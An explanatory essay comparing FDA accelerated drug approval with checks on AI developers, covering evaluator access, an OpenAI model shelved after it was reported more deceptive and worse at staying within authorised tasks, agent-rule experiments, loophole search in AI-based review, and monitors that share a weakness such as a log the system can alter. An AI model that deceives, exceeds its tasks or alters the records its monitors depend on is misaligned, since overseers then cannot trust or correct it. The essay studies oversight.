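Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used accelerated approval to approve some drugs on a surrogate while trying to keep the decision open to revision. It can approve a drug for a serious condition if the drug improves a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. For cancer drugs, that measurement is usually the share of patients whose tumours shrink. The manufacturer must then run a confirmatory trial. If the trial succeeds, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If the trial fails, or the company does not carry it out diligently, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

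Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, followed 166 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, 102 had regular approval, 30 had lost approval and 34 were still pending. Only 34 of those 102 (33 per cent) had lengthened patients' survival in the confirmatory trial. Researchers had reported quality-of-life results for 35, and 14 of those showed an improvement. If none of the 30 withdrawn uses lengthened survival, about a quarter of the 132 decided uses did.

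The other drugs may still have been useful, because a trial may be too small or too short to detect longer survival, and later treatments can hide a difference. Tibau and colleagues also used a European scale that accounts for survival, side effects and quality of life. They rated 46 of the 98 trials they could assess as showing a high benefit, and 23 as showing a low one.

A study of a more recent group of drugs found that regulators often granted regular approval without confirmed clinical benefit. According to the American Association for Cancer Research release *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024), 46 cancer drugs received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, 43 per cent had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials, but 63 per cent had regular approval, so at least nine drugs gained it without that evidence.

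The confirmatory trials often replaced one surrogate with another. Of 48 conversions between 2013 and 2023, 40 per cent relied on longer survival and 44 per cent on a longer time before the cancer grew or the patient died. Most of the others relied on tumour shrinkage. In one case the FDA converted an approval despite a negative trial. Edward Cliff, the study's senior author, points out that the FDA gives up much of its leverage once it converts an approval, because it is then harder to get further trials finished or to remove the drug.

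Withdrawals have been slow. Tibau and colleagues found a median time to withdrawal of 3.8 years, and a quarter of withdrawals took more than 7.9 years. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* covers 23 withdrawn uses whose original evidence came from trials without a comparison group. Their withdrawal took an average of 5.0 years, and the slowest took 10.1. AACR reports that the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years over its study period. The study's timing may explain part of that fall, since a drug approved in 2017 could not have been on the market for 9.9 years by early 2024.

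In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) estimated that about 179,000 people in Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, received cancer drugs under accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. About 17 per cent took them for uses that later lost approval, and 45 per cent took drugs that lengthened survival.

Early access still gave patients an estimated 76,000 extra years of life, at an additional cost of $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life. Three approvals, for melanoma and lung cancer, accounted for 68 per cent of the gain. Requiring survival data from the start would have spared many patients a useless drug, but delayed those three approvals. These estimates are approximate because they come from a model that extends trial results to Medicare patients.

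The repair with the best evidence is to start the confirmatory trial before approval. Tibau and colleagues found that conversion took a median of 2.8 years when the trial was already under way at approval and 5.6 years when it was not. Companies may start trials earlier for drugs they expect to succeed, so the early start may not explain the whole difference. *New Draft Guidance From FDA*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, mentions trials that still had no final plan or no patients more than a year after approval.

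In 2022, Congress gave the FDA stronger powers to require a company to start a confirmatory trial before approval or within a set period afterwards. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the FDA can also set enrolment targets and a completion date, and that companies must report progress about every 180 days. If a company does not meet these conditions, the FDA can withdraw approval through a faster procedure. But the agency still has to enforce the deadlines. In the comparison of single-arm approvals, 18 of the 67 American drugs still awaiting confirmation had passed the time limit for their trials.

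### Who can examine or stop an AI developer?

Outside assessors of AI developers have gained much better access in late 2026, but this access depends on the developers' agreement. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

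In November OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

This access has already produced criticism that outsiders could hardly have made without it. METR used internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, and separately concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much its progress was accelerating. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so readers cannot check much of the evidence for METR's conclusion. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks,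 but bank regulators can order changes, while METR can only publish.

Developers can also stop their own systems. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. This is good evidence that internal rules can delay a valuable product. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, so the case does not show what would happen if it wanted to release a model that outsiders considered unsafe.

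Some of the American government's powers over AI models are binding. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes a June executive order that disclaims any licensing requirement and sets up a voluntary framework under which the government can examine leading models up to 30 days before release. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the testing framework.

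| Power | Accelerated drug approval | Leading American AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Binding: the FDA decides which surrogates and trials it will accept | Voluntary: OpenAI applied its own standard to GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Seeing results | Binding: companies must report on their trials | Voluntary: developers agree access with assessors |
| Stopping the product | Binding: the FDA can withdraw approval | Both: OpenAI shelved its own model, and the government used export controls against Anthropic |

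Export controls let the government act within days, which the FDA has rarely done. But a developer can plan for the FDA's deadlines and required trials, and can challenge the agency if it misapplies them. Both are much harder when the government does not publish its tests.

### Do written rules make AI agents behave better?

Developers can also give an agent rules and checks to follow as it works. Johnson and Naimi (2026) tested this on simulated healthcare tasks in *When Agent Governance Helps*. In some tasks, the agent requested an insurer's permission for a treatment (prior authorisation), and in others it acted for the insurer and decided whether to pay (utilisation management). Johnson and Naimi added a procedure of about 5,200 characters to the agent's instructions, covering how to plan, what to check and which decisions to leave to people. They also tried a single sentence instructing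 the agent to reread everything it had entered and confirm that the system had saved it.

The table gives the number of tasks on which the agent met every requirement.

| Model | Tasks | No added rules | Full procedure | One-sentence check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, a smaller open model | 20 of both kinds | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25 prior authorisation | 6 | 10 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25 utilisation management | 2 | 4 | – |
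| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25 prior authorisation | 3 | 8 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 prior authorisation | 7 | 7 | – |

Johnson and Naimi conclude that a long procedure helps only if the model has capacity to spare. The smaller models often took an action and moved on without confirming that it had worked, a failure that the single sentence addressed directly. Shortening the full procedure to about 1,200 characters undid most of the harm it had done to Qwen3.6. Even a strong model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a clearly lower average score on utilisation management with the procedure that had helped it with prior authorisation.

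Specific rules worked better than general ones. When Johnson and Naimi gave Opus 4.8 a checklist for each case, drawn from that case's policy and published medical standards, it passed 17 of the 25 prior-authorisation tasks instead of 10. They wrote the checklists without using the hidden answers, though they developed the method while working on the same benchmark.

The samples are small, and each model usually attempted each task only once, so an increase from two successes to four in 20 tasks could easily be chance. The benchmark also measures whether an agent completes its work, not whether it behaves safely. Johnson and Naimi tested 8 of their framework's 26 components in full and 4 in part, and left out human approval and the permanent record of decisions. The experiment therefore provides much more evidence about instructions than about the power to contest or stop what an agent does.

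In *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Ruddell (2026) reports a smaller test of structured prompts and required checks on three small models. Phi-3-mini improved, while Gemma-3 and Llama-3.2 stayed the same. Ruddell judged the improvement by eye and did not record the new accuracy. The abstract also describes one model as getting worse, but the results table shows no such case. At most, these results are a reason to test a set of rules on each model that will use it.

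Ruddell also examined whether monitors could catch a mistake before a model committed to it. On an arithmetic puzzle with misleading instructions, Phi-3-mini's internal activity changed 57 tokens (words or parts of words) before it settled on the wrong answer. Two other models showed no such early signal. When Ruddell added the usual randomness to Phi-3-mini's output, the signal appeared in only 17 of 50 runs. Mistral-7B-Instruct, one of the two models without the signal, was easy to correct, but a supervisor would not have known when to correct it.

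### Searching the rules for loopholes

People can search a set of rules for loopholes much as a solver searches for a high score. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) applies this idea to governments that use AI for administrative decisions. To make those decisions defensible, officials turn broad laws into stable tests that each action either passes or fails. The tests help courts and auditors spot abuse, but they also help a later government that wants to abuse its power, because it inherits the tests and can learn exactly what passes.

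Peterson imagines a leader who wants to turn a regulatory agency against political opponents. In a traditional agency, the leader would have to persuade many officials to apply the rules selectively, and any of them might refuse or tell a journalist. If an AI system reviews the agency's actions, loyal officials can instead redraft an action until it passes.

In Peterson's model, a harmful action succeeds if it passes review and then survives long enough to matter. Let *p* be the chance that one draft does both, *M* the number of drafts that officials can try at each decision point, and *N* the number of decision points. The chance of at least one success is

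1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*MN*</sup>

Suppose *p* is one in 1,000. With ten drafts at each of 100 decision points, the chance is 63 per cent. If officials can submit only one draft at each point, it falls to about 10 per cent. If they keep ten drafts but faster appeals halve *p*, it falls from 63 to 39 per cent. Faster appeals and limits on repeated attempts therefore protect people even when some loopholes remain.

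More detailed rules have two opposite effects. They make open lawbreaking easier to detect, but they also make review more predictable and so easier to game. Peterson combines these effects in a formula for the chance *F* that a hostile government succeeds by either route:

*F* = 1 − (1 − *F*<sub>0</sub>) *e*<sup>−(*μ*<sub>0</sub> + *ηxs*)</sup>

*F*<sub>0</sub> is the chance that open abuse succeeds, *x* is the scale on which the government uses the system, and *s* measures, from 0 to 1, how fully officials have standardised the review. The constant *μ*<sub>0</sub> covers loopholes that exist without the system, and *η* is smaller when safeguards are stronger. For illustration, suppose *F*<sub>0</sub> = 0.4(1 − *s*)², *μ*<sub>0</sub> = 0 and *ηx* = 0.4.

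| Standardisation (*s*) | Open abuse succeeds | Search for loopholes succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| 0.25 | 23% | 10% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 18% | 26% |
| 0.75 | 3% | 26% | 28% |
| 1 | 0% | 33% | 33% |

The first reforms help greatly, but once standardisation passes about 0.54, more of it increases the danger. Doubling the system's scale would lower this turning point to about 0.23. Yet a larger system generally needs more standardisation, because human reviewers cannot examine every unclear case. A government that expands quickly may therefore move past the safest point. Peterson shows that its successors may not fully reverse the expansion after the original pressure ends.

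The model is theoretical, and nobody has measured its quantities in a real government. But the mechanism is realistic. A J.P. Morgan subsidiary searched the rules of California's electricity market in much the same way.

In Peterson's model, better records for courts and auditors always reduce the risk, while more predictable criteria for insiders increase it. A government can therefore improve the records, limit repeated submissions and separate the officials who run the review from those who want its approval. Peterson does not recommend vague rules or secret decisions. Predictable criteria also help honest officials and citizens know what the rules require, a benefit that the formula for *F* leaves out.

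### Safeguards that fail together

Several imperfect safeguards can together give strong protection if they fail for different reasons. Suppose an automated monitor, an internal reviewer and an outside assessor each miss 10 per cent of a system's failures. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same failure 0.1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose that a shared cause disables all three in 5 per cent of cases. For instance, they may all rely on a log that the system can alter. Each still misses 10 per cent overall, so each must miss about 5.3 per cent of the remaining cases, since 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 is about 0.10. The chance that all three miss a failure is then

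0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

or about 5 per cent. This is 50 times the figure for independent safeguards, although each safeguard is exactly as good as before.

| Safeguards | Failures that all of them miss |
|---|---|
| Three independent safeguards, each missing 10% | 0.1% |
| Three with the shared cause | 5.0% |
| Four with the shared cause | 5.0% |
| Two with the shared cause and an independent one that misses 10% | 0.5% |
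| Two with the shared cause and an independent one that misses 30% | 1.6% |

A fourth safeguard that relies on the same log adds almost no protection. Replacing one of the three with an independent safeguard that misses 30 per cent of failures is much better, even though that safeguard, taken alone, misses more than any of the others. An assessor who interviews staff and inspects the computers directly may miss many failures, but not the same ones as a monitor that reads the log.

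Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal whether their misses share a cause, because each would miss 10 per cent of failures either way. Testers have to present the same failures to all three. If they planted 100 known failures, the probability that at least one would get past all three safeguards would be about 99 per cent if the shared cause existed, and only about 10 per cent if the safeguards were independent. This works only if the planted failures can trigger the shared cause, so a test that never lets the system alter its log would not detect the problem.

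Voluntary powers can fail together because they all depend on the developer's consent. A company under commercial pressure could lower its release standard, narrow an assessor's access and delay a critical report in the same month. A regulator with the legal power to stop the system does not need that consent. But if the regulator learns about the system only from the company's reports, it will miss whatever the company leaves out.
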